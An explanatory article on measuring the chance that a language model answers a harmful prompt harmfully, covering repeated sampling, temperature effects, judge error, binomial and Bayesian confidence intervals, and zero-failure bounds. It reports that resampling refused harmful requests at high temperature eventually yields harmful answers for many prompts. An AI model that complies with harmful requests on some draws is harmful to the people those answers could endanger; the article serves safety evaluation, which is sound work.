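# Estimating how often a prompt produces a harmful response: repeated sampling, rare-event methods and safety claims

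## What the harm probability of a prompt is

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants, writes its answers partly at random. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model asked for bomb-making instructions nearly always refuses. But sending exactly the same request again produces a new answer, and one answer in a thousand or one in a million may comply. Every prompt (the text a user sends) therefore has a harm probability, the chance that a single response to it is harmful. Testers estimate it by sending the prompt many times and counting the harmful responses. Most safety benchmarks take less computation because they collect only one response, or a handful, for each of several hundred prompts.

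### How a model samples a response

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt and the response so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

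This process is the basis on which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define the quantity of interest. They fix a prompt, a model, a length limit and a judge, meaning whatever labels a response harmful or harmless: a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human reader. Then

p = P(the judge labels the response harmful | prompt, model, sampling settings)

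where the sampling settings are the temperature and truncation rules explained below, the length limit, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text). In principle p is a plain sum: list every possible response, keep those that the judge labels harmful, and add up their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens, though, the list has up to 10⁵⁰⁰ entries. So testers fall back on plain sampling. They draw n responses, count the harmful ones, and divide by n.

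### What p depends on

Temperature is a number T that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a refusing first token has probability 0.999 and a complying one, such as "Sure", has 0.001. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At T = 2 the complying token's probability rises to about 0.031, and at T = 0.5 it falls to about 0.000001. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

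Truncation rules discard unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. In the example above, it would delete "Sure" at all three temperatures, so any harmful response that had to start with that word would become impossible.

The effect on real models can be large. For one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on 2,650 prompts at the high setting of 2.0. When they resampled the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, between 84% and 98% of the responses were still refusals, depending on the model. For 14.5% to 38% of those prompts, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer. (Some of those answers were harmless, since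 about half of the prompts were ones that a model ought to answer.)

Higher temperature does not always mean more harm, though. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four models on 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. But the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because a higher temperature also produces more muddled text. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), the measure of safety failures rises steadily with temperature and with the nucleus threshold on four benchmarks, but it also rises with the number of samples. More varied output can make more prompts fail at least once without making the average response more harmful.

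The limit on response length can affect p because a response cut off early may never reach its harmful part. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a text is harmful, it stays harmful no matter what follows. Under that assumption, a longer limit cannot lower p. The assumption fails if a judge reads the whole response and rates it harmless because it later retracts the harmful part.

An estimate of p made without the operator's system prompt can be off by a factor of ten for the product that people use. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, and sampled 25 responses to each. Without a safety prompt, 485 of the 7,825 responses were unsafe, or 6.2%. With one paragraph in the system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, 46 were unsafe, or 0.6%.

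Finally, p depends on the judge, since the judge is part of its definition. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of its responses was. Under a keyword rule, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, all 50 requests were successes. When a second language model scored how specific and convincing each response was, half of the requests were.

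### When samples are independent draws

Simple counting works only if each response is an independent draw from the same distribution. This is a good assumption when each call starts a new conversation, because the model keeps nothing from the previous call, the prompt is identical, and new random numbers decide each token. The number of harmful responses in n calls then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Asking again within the same chat changes the distribution, because the earlier response becomes part of the prompt.

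Some failures of independence come from the testing software. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can store responses and return the stored copy when an identical request comes in. As UK AISI's *Caching* page explains, the tool by default counts the repetition number as part of the request, so that repeats stay distinct. A tester who switches that option off may collect one response a thousand times over. (Prompt caching by model providers is harmless here: it saves the work of processing the input, and the output is still a new draw.)

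Reused seeds have a similar effect. A seed is the starting value of the random-number generator, and vLLM, a common program for running open models, sets it to 0 by default. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, separate runs can then give the same results even at temperatures above zero. Two runs of 1,000 samples might therefore provide only as much information as one.

Comparing texts across runs is an easy check. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 28,470 responses from one run with their counterparts in another and found 181 identical pairs for Qwen and 11 for Gemma, a Google model. A few matches don't indicate a problem, because short refusals recur by chance at the low temperature they used, 0.2.

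A harder case is a model that changes during the test. Companies that host models can alter the weights, filters or serving software behind a fixed name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that they may do so in response to new jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), with little outside monitoring. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration that served it. Even the dated versions, which users take to be frozen, each had between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behaviour changed. But if behaviour does change during a test, the count of harmful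 responses combines results from different versions. For example, if a tester draws 5,000 samples at p = 0.001 and 5,000 more after a patch brings p to zero, the estimate will be near 0.0005, which is not the harm probability of either version.

### What greedy decoding leaves unmeasured

Many evaluations use greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat. It yields one response per prompt, so the estimate of p can only be 0 or 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a jailbreak prompt whose greedy response was safe, so its estimated risk was zero, but several sampled responses to the same prompt were harmful. The estimate of zero is correct for a product that decodes greedily, but it gives almost no information about one that samples at temperature 1.

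Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. In Larsen's tests at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label across seeds, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge. The judge's inconsistency alone explained at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5.

### Two rates that resemble p

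A benchmark score from one response per prompt is the share of prompts that failed on one try. Its expected value is the average of the prompts' harm probabilities, which doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose one prompt in a set of 100 always fails and the rest never do, while every prompt in a second set of 100 has p = 0.01. Both sets have an expected score of 1%. After 100 tries per prompt, one prompt in the first set will have failed at least once, compared with about 63 in the second.

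Broadwater and Broadwater found something close to the second pattern. On 5,694 benchmark prompts, Qwen's share of unsafe responses was almost the same with five samples per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Papers often report the any-of-k rate (the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in k samples) as the "attack success rate", which is also the name for the single-try score.

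The other rate is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt fails. It is the average of p over a population of prompts, such as a month of user traffic. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated this rate for deterministic responses, where the only randomness is in which prompt is drawn. When responses are sampled, a rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million tries. An operator can lower the rate by blocking known bad prompts only in the first case, because in the second every prompt is equally likely to fail.

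### Ten thousand samples per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct measurement of p for individual requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once by greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than three million sampled responses per model. A classifier trained for the benchmark scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

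| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% corresponds to one request and 17.9% to 56. Most of the requests that account for the difference between the two columns have a small p, often well under 1%, so an estimate from one or ten samples would usually be zero.

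The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples it gave them to more. A developer choosing between the two on a standard benchmark could therefore pick the one that fails on more requests at high volume. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that comparisons between models changed under repeated sampling.

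All five models are small, and none of them reasons at length before answering, so the percentages are weak evidence about the frontier systems of late 2026. Angell and colleagues ran the 10,000-sample counts mainly as a benchmark for importance sampling, a method that needs less compute and draws samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model.

### Judge error as a floor

Every figure so far passes through a judge, and judges make mistakes. Let the sensitivity be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. From here on p means the true rate of harm, apart from the judge's errors. Then

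measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

When p is small, the second term is much larger than the first. For example, if a judge has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a prompt has p = 0.00001, the judge flags about 1,009 of a million responses, of which 9 are harmful. If p were zero, it would flag about 1,000. This judge's flags therefore can't reveal a p far below 0.1%, and more sampling does not help, because false alarms increase in proportion to true ones.

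A standard correction solves the equation for p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

p = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction with a confidence interval instead of the raw rate. The correction works well for common failures. But in the example above, the tester would have to know the false-positive rate to within 1% of its own value, which would require about ten million harmless responses with reliable labels. Reading all 1,009 flagged responses by hand is far less work and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

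Published checks of judges are far less precise than that. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human on 200 responses. Of the responses the judge flagged, 81.1% were real failures, and it caught 76.0% of all real failures. These percentages imply 17 false alarms among 104 harmless responses, or 16%. But the judge flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's responses, so the 200 cannot have been a representative sample, and their error rates do not apply where harm is rare.

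False alarms distort counts of prompts with at least one harmful response even more. With a false-positive rate of just 0.01%, a prompt that never produces a harmful response has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. False alarms alone probably don't explain the table above. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests had no flags in 10,000 samples, which would be very unlikely if the classifier's false-positive rate were much above 0.002% for all requests. At that rate, about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B would have at least one false alarm, well below the 74% observed to have a flag. The classifier may err more often on one model's style of refusal than on another's, and Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation. The figure for Olmo-3-7B is the most vulnerable to this error, since a false-positive rate of 0.002% could account for all of it.

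### Small probabilities at scale

Such small probabilities matter because models receive so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If every message had a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, there would be about 2,500 harmful responses a day. Most messages are far less risky than that, though a few are far riskier. The real daily total is the sum of p over all the messages sent, so it depends on what people ask as well as on the model. Measuring a p of 10⁻⁶ by plain sampling takes many responses even for one prompt, because ten million responses would contain only about ten harmful ones.

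## Confidence intervals from a count of harmful responses

A prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ produces an average of ten harmful responses in ten million, but one run might produce seven and another fourteen. Testers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of values of p compatible with the observed count. The various formulas for this interval nearly agree once the count reaches about ten, but they can differ a lot when it is only one or two, which is common for a well-trained model.

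### The binomial model

Suppose a tester draws n independent responses to one prompt and the judge labels x of them harmful. Any particular order of outcomes with x harmful responses has probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, because the probabilities of independent draws multiply. There are n!/(x!(n − x)!) such orders. Adding them up gives the binomial distribution:

P(x harmful in n) = n!/(x!(n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

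If the true rate of harmful responses is p = 1% and a tester samples n = 100 responses, the chance of seeing no harmful responses is 36.6%, of one 37.0%, of two 18.5%, and of three or more 7.9%. So testers who each sample the same prompt 100 times will often report different estimates, such as 0%, 1% or 2%, even if none of them made a mistake.

The count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the typical error as a fraction of p, which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Relative precision therefore depends on the expected number of harmful responses, np, rather than on n alone. With ten expected, the typical error is about 32% of p. With 100 expected, it is about 10%, whether they come from a thousand samples or a billion.

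The model requires the same p for every draw, so it doesn't directly apply to counts pooled from different prompts. If the judge makes errors, the formulas below give an interval for the measured rate, before any correction for those errors.

### What 95% confidence means

A procedure for computing intervals has 95% confidence if, over many repetitions of the test, at least 95% of the intervals contain p. The percentage that contain p is the procedure's coverage. For a given p and n, coverage equals the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains p, so calculating it doesn't require simulation.

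Coverage describes the procedure, not the probability that p lies in the particular interval a tester has computed. Suppose a lab draws 100 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, all with p = 0.01%. About ten prompts will produce a harmful response. For those prompts, the Clopper-Pearson interval described below starts at 0.025% or higher and so misses p. The intervals for the rest contain p, so coverage is about 99%, but a reader who looks only at the prompts that produced a harmful response will see only intervals that miss p.

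A statement such as "p is between 0.025% and 5.4% with probability 95%" needs an assumption about which values of p were plausible before the test. Bayesian intervals make that assumption explicit.

### Four intervals

Write p̂ for the estimate x/n. The normal approximation treats p̂ as if it followed a bell curve, and takes 1.96 standard errors on each side because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre:

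p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal-approximation interval works well for large counts. For 1 harmful response in 100, though, the 95% interval is −0.95% to 2.95%, and a probability cannot be negative. If no response is harmful, the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the probability of a harmful response is zero.

The trouble comes from using p̂ to compute the standard error, since an estimate that is too low also makes the error look too small. The Wilson interval avoids this by using p itself. It contains every value of p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

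[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 1 in 100 this is 0.18% to 5.4%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Its upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer harmful responses would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the value at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 1 harmful response in 100, the lower limit is 0.025%, the value of p at which the chance of at least one harmful response, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, equals 0.025. The upper limit is 5.4%. Whatever the true p is, each limit falls on the wrong side of it at most 2.5% of the time, so coverage is at least 95%, which is why people often call the interval "exact".

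A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit, so the tester can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that limit. If 1 of 100 sampled responses is harmful, the upper limit at 95% confidence is then 4.7%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. The prior is usually a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying this density by the binomial probability of the data adds the new counts to the exponents, so the distribution after the test is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to the 97.5% point. If a = b = 1, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, and 1 harmful response in 100 gives an interval of 0.24% to 5.4%.

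| Interval | 1 harmful in 100 | 10 harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.038% to 0.162% |
| Wilson | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.054% to 0.184% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.025% to 5.4% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.24% to 5.4% | 0.055% to 0.184% |

In both cases, the upper limits are almost identical for every method except the normal approximation, so a tester who only wants to know how large p could be can use any of the other three. The lower limits for 1 in 100 differ by a factor of ten, so with a single harmful response, a claim that p is *at least* some value depends heavily on the formula.

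Nazeri and colleagues computed 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals for a single prompt and plotted the limits as the samples came in. The upper limit falls slowly during a run of harmless responses and jumps whenever a harmful one appears. At 95% confidence, for example, 1 harmful response in 999 gives an upper limit of 0.56%. If the next response is also harmful, the upper limit rises to 0.72% and the lower limit from 0.0025% to 0.024%.

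### Coverage against width

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees coverage but is also the widest on average, and statisticians disagree about whether the guarantee is worth the width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, think it usually isn't. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sample sizes from 3 to 100. Even with 100 samples, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and the researchers recommend either.

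Arawjo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* while choosing the default methods for evalstats, a free software package. Arawjo's simulations covered twelve true rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes up to 100, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination. The Jeffreys interval in the table is a Bayesian interval with a = b = ½.

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
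|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The normal approximation's worst result comes from tests that contain no failures. At a true failure rate of 2%, a test with 15 samples has a 74% chance of containing none, and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero, which excludes the true rate. Arawjo chose the Wilson interval as the default for yes-or-no results. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package.

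Neither study provides much evidence about rare harm. Only about one in a hundred of the rates that Bowyer and colleagues drew in their main simulation would have been below 1%, and Arawjo tested nothing below 2%. For some lower rates, coverage can be calculated from the binomial formula. At p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, where the tester expects one harmful response, coverage is 63% for the normal approximation, 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. The Wilson interval excludes p whenever the count is three or more, because its lower limit is already just above 0.1% at a count of three. In those cases it overstates the risk, which is less dangerous in a safety test than understating it.

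There is a good case for using Clopper-Pearson when harm is rare. Its extra width is mostly at the lower end, which rarely matters to a safety claim, and evaluators don't have to check its coverage for their particular p and n. Wilson is a reasonable choice for routine comparisons of failure rates of a few percent or more.

### What the prior does when the count is small

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as having already observed *a* harmful responses and *b* harmless ones. After *x* harmful responses in *n* samples, the posterior mean is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With the uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) and 1 harmful response in 100, that mean is 2/102, or about 2%, twice the raw estimate. The uniform prior puts 99% of its probability on values of *p* above 1%, which is a strange assumption about a model trained to refuse.

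The Jeffreys prior adds less, and gives an interval of 0.11% to 4.6% for the same data. If the tester knows that similar models fail about once in a thousand samples, and chooses a = 1 and b = 999 to express this, the interval becomes 0.022% to 0.51%. The data haven't changed, but the upper limit is less than a tenth of what it was under the uniform prior, because this prior has the same effect as adding 999 harmless responses that the model never gave.

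With 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the same two priors give upper limits of 0.184% and 0.167%, a difference that few decisions would depend on. The effect of the prior depends on the number of harmful responses, so more samples reduce it more slowly when p is very small. A tester with only one or two harmful responses should report the interval under more than one prior, or use Clopper-Pearson, which doesn't need a prior.

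Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They also tested cases where these priors are wrong because the true rates cluster, for instance around 17%. Their Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly with more data. An optimistic prior like the one above can instead make the interval too narrow and too low. A developer's safety claim that relies on such a prior can be no stronger than the evidence for the prior.

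### How many samples a chosen precision takes

A margin of error only makes sense relative to the true rate p. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) illustrates this with a margin of plus or minus 4 percentage points, which is reasonable when p is 10%. When p is 0.1%, the standard formula gives a sample size of three for that margin, and the resulting interval contains p only 0.3% of the time.

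Suppose instead that the tester wants the margin to be a fraction r of p. Setting the normal approximation's margin equal to rp gives

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = rp, so n = (1.96/r)² × (1 − p)/p

Estimating a harmful-response rate of p = 10⁻³ to within plus or minus 50% of its value takes about 15,000 samples. At p = 10⁻⁴ it takes about 150,000. Shrinking the margin to 10% multiplies these numbers by 25. McGrath and Burke calculate that coverage at plus or minus 50% is about 93%, slightly under the target, and recommend margins between 10% and 50%. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 40% more samples for the same margin. At plus or minus 40% and p = 10⁻³, it takes 34,000 samples instead of 24,000.

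When p is small, a relative margin of r requires an expected count of harmful responses, np, of about (1.96/r)², whatever p is. A 50% margin requires about 15 harmful responses and a 10% margin about 384. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request, which gives a 50% margin or better only for requests with p of at least about 0.15%. At p = 0.01%, 10,000 samples would contain one harmful response on average, which is enough to show that the request can produce one but not to estimate p within a factor of two.

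To use the formula, the tester has to know p roughly before starting. If the guess is ten times too high, the test will produce about a tenth of the harmful responses it needs. One way to avoid this is to choose the number of harmful responses in advance and keep sampling until the test produces that many.

### Stopping at a harmful response

The simplest version is to sample until the first harmful response and then stop. It is tempting because it saves computation, and it's all a tester needs to show that a prompt can fail. Suppose the first harmful response is sample number T. The obvious estimate of p is 1/T, but it is too high on average:

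average of 1/T = p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.001 this equals 0.0069, almost seven times the true value. One test in a thousand ends at the first sample and gives an estimate of 100%. Those tests alone add 0.001 to the average, as much as p itself. The median estimate is also too high, at about 0.0014, because half of all tests end by sample 693. If a benchmark stopped this way on every prompt and averaged the estimates, the bias would remain however many prompts it contained.

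The remedy is to continue to the r-th harmful response, with r at least 2, and to estimate p as

(r − 1)/(T − 1)

where T is now the number of the sample at which the r-th harmful response arrives. The last sample is harmful by design and so provides no evidence about the rate, and the formula leaves it out of both counts. To see that the estimate is right on average, start from the probability of stopping at sample t, which is C(t − 1, r − 1) × pʳ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ʳ, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Multiplying by (r − 1)/(t − 1) turns C(t − 1, r − 1) into C(t − 2, r − 2). What remains is p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th harmful response arrives at sample t − 1. Those probabilities add up to one over all t, so the average is exactly p.

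The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described this method, now known as inverse binomial sampling, in 1945. Mendo and Hernando (2008) explain in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* that its relative accuracy hardly depends on p. For r of 3 or more, the average squared error is below p²/(r − 2). Stopping at the tenth harmful response (r = 10) gives a typical error of at most 35% of p, whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million. The expected number of samples is r/p, so it grows as p gets smaller.

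Mendo and Hernando also worked out the best guarantee possible for any estimate of this kind. With r = 17 and a slightly adjusted formula, the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of p at least 90% of the time, for every p. An older type of guarantee requires many more samples. For the plain estimate r/T, a theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) requires 42 harmful responses for an error below 50% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence it requires 52, or about 52,000 samples at p = 0.001.

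The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid for a test that stops at the r-th harmful response. Its lower limit is exactly right for this design, and its upper limit is slightly higher than necessary. The tester still needs to set a maximum number of samples, because testing a prompt with p = 10⁻⁹ could otherwise take years. If the test reaches that maximum first, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the count so far is also valid.

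### Checking the results during the test

Stopping because the results look good raises the chance of a false safety claim above the stated error rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that p is below 1%, using the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence. One harmful response in 473 samples is just few enough, and so are 2 in 628 or 3 in 773. The developer checks at each of these points and stops at the first success. If p is really 1%, the first check wrongly succeeds 5.0% of the time, the second adds 2.1 percentage points, and the third adds 1.5. The total is 8.6%, although the developer would report 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, the developer would eventually succeed with certainty even then.

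A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that with 95% probability *all* of them contain p. The tester can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence for repeated samples from a single prompt, with sampling continuing until the whole interval is below or above the failure rate the user tolerates. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for average benchmark scores, so that testers can stop before asking every question.

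*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. Let δ be the total allowed error, say 0.05. After sample n, the interval may fail with probability δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these allowances add up to exactly δ. The interval is then

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

This is nearly useless for rare harm. After 10,000 samples the margin is 3.4 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 19 million. The margin is wide partly because it allows for repeated looks at the data, and partly because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where results vary most. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that a rule based on this inequality can be conservative when p is small. Even for a single planned analysis, the inequality requires 7.4 million samples for a margin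 of 0.0005, compared with the 15,000 calculated above for p = 0.001.

Testers can do much better by dividing the same error allowance among Clopper-Pearson intervals. Someone who plans ten checks can compute each interval at 99.5% confidence. Each then has at most a 0.5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that any of the ten misses it is at most 5%. With ten harmful responses in 10,000, the interval is 0.034% to 0.23%, compared with 0.048% to 0.18% if only one check was planned.

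The tester doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. Suppose the tester checks at 1,250 samples and again each time the number doubles, and allows the k-th check an error probability of 6δ/(π²k²). The fourth check comes at 10,000 samples, where ten harmful responses give an interval of 0.029% to 0.24%. Between checks the tester keeps the latest interval, and can stop at any time because of the budget or the result.

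## What zero harmful responses show

Tests of a well-trained model often produce no harmful responses. The estimate x/n is then zero, whether the tester drew ten samples or ten million. The upper limit on p is far lower with ten million samples, and it has a simple formula when the count is zero.

### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

One response is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

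(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean samples this is 2.95%. It is the Clopper-Pearson limit again, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

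The approximation 3/n overestimates the bound, which is the safe direction. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculated that it is 7.8% too high at n = 20 and more than 20% too high below n = 9. Using 3/(n + 1.7) instead reduces the error to about 1% for any n of 3 or more. Browne also mistakenly wrote 0.95 instead of 0.05 in the exact formula, which the published reply corrected. For 100 clean samples, the incorrect formula gives a bound of 0.05%, almost sixty times too low.

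*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, illustrates how to report such a result. In a check of 20 components, none triggered a false positive. The paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-positive rate, compares it with a tolerance of 20% chosen in advance, and adds that the result doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives.

The bound is the worst case that fits the data, and the true p may be far lower, so the bound is poorly suited to comparing two versions of a model. Suppose the old version has p = 0.1% and the new one gives 500 clean responses. The bound for the new version is 0.6%, so the test can't show that it is safer. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* discusses a medical case with the same numbers and recommends 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is 0.08% here. That is slightly lower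 than the old version's 0.1%, but the old version would also give 500 clean responses 61% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is very weak.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

When none of n responses is harmful, some papers and software report an upper limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n because ln 0.025 is about −3.7. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided formula at 99% confidence, which gives about 5.3/n, compared with 4.6/n for a one-sided bound.

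With a count of zero, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so the 2.5% chance of error reserved for it seems wasted. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use the one-sided formula, but has to decide this before seeing the data. Someone who plans a two-sided interval and switches after seeing no harmful responses can raise the overall chance of error from 5% to about 6%. The two-sided interval needs about 23% more samples to reach the same upper limit. For a limit below 1%, that means 368 harmless responses instead of 299.

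### What a prior contributes

After n clean samples, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. With the uniform prior, where a = b = 1, p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) with 95% probability, which is about 3/(n + 1). The uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one more clean sample. The near-match with the rule of three is something of a coincidence, because the Jeffreys prior, a = b = ½, is an equally common neutral prior and gives about 1.9/n. For 100 clean samples, the bound is 2.9% with the uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior.

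The prior matters so much because clean samples increase only the exponent of 1 − p in the Beta density and leave the exponent of p unchanged. They make large values of p unlikely, but how steeply the density rises as p approaches zero depends entirely on a. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) varied a with b = a. After ten clean observations, the upper bound on p was 23.8% at a = 1 and approached zero as a did.

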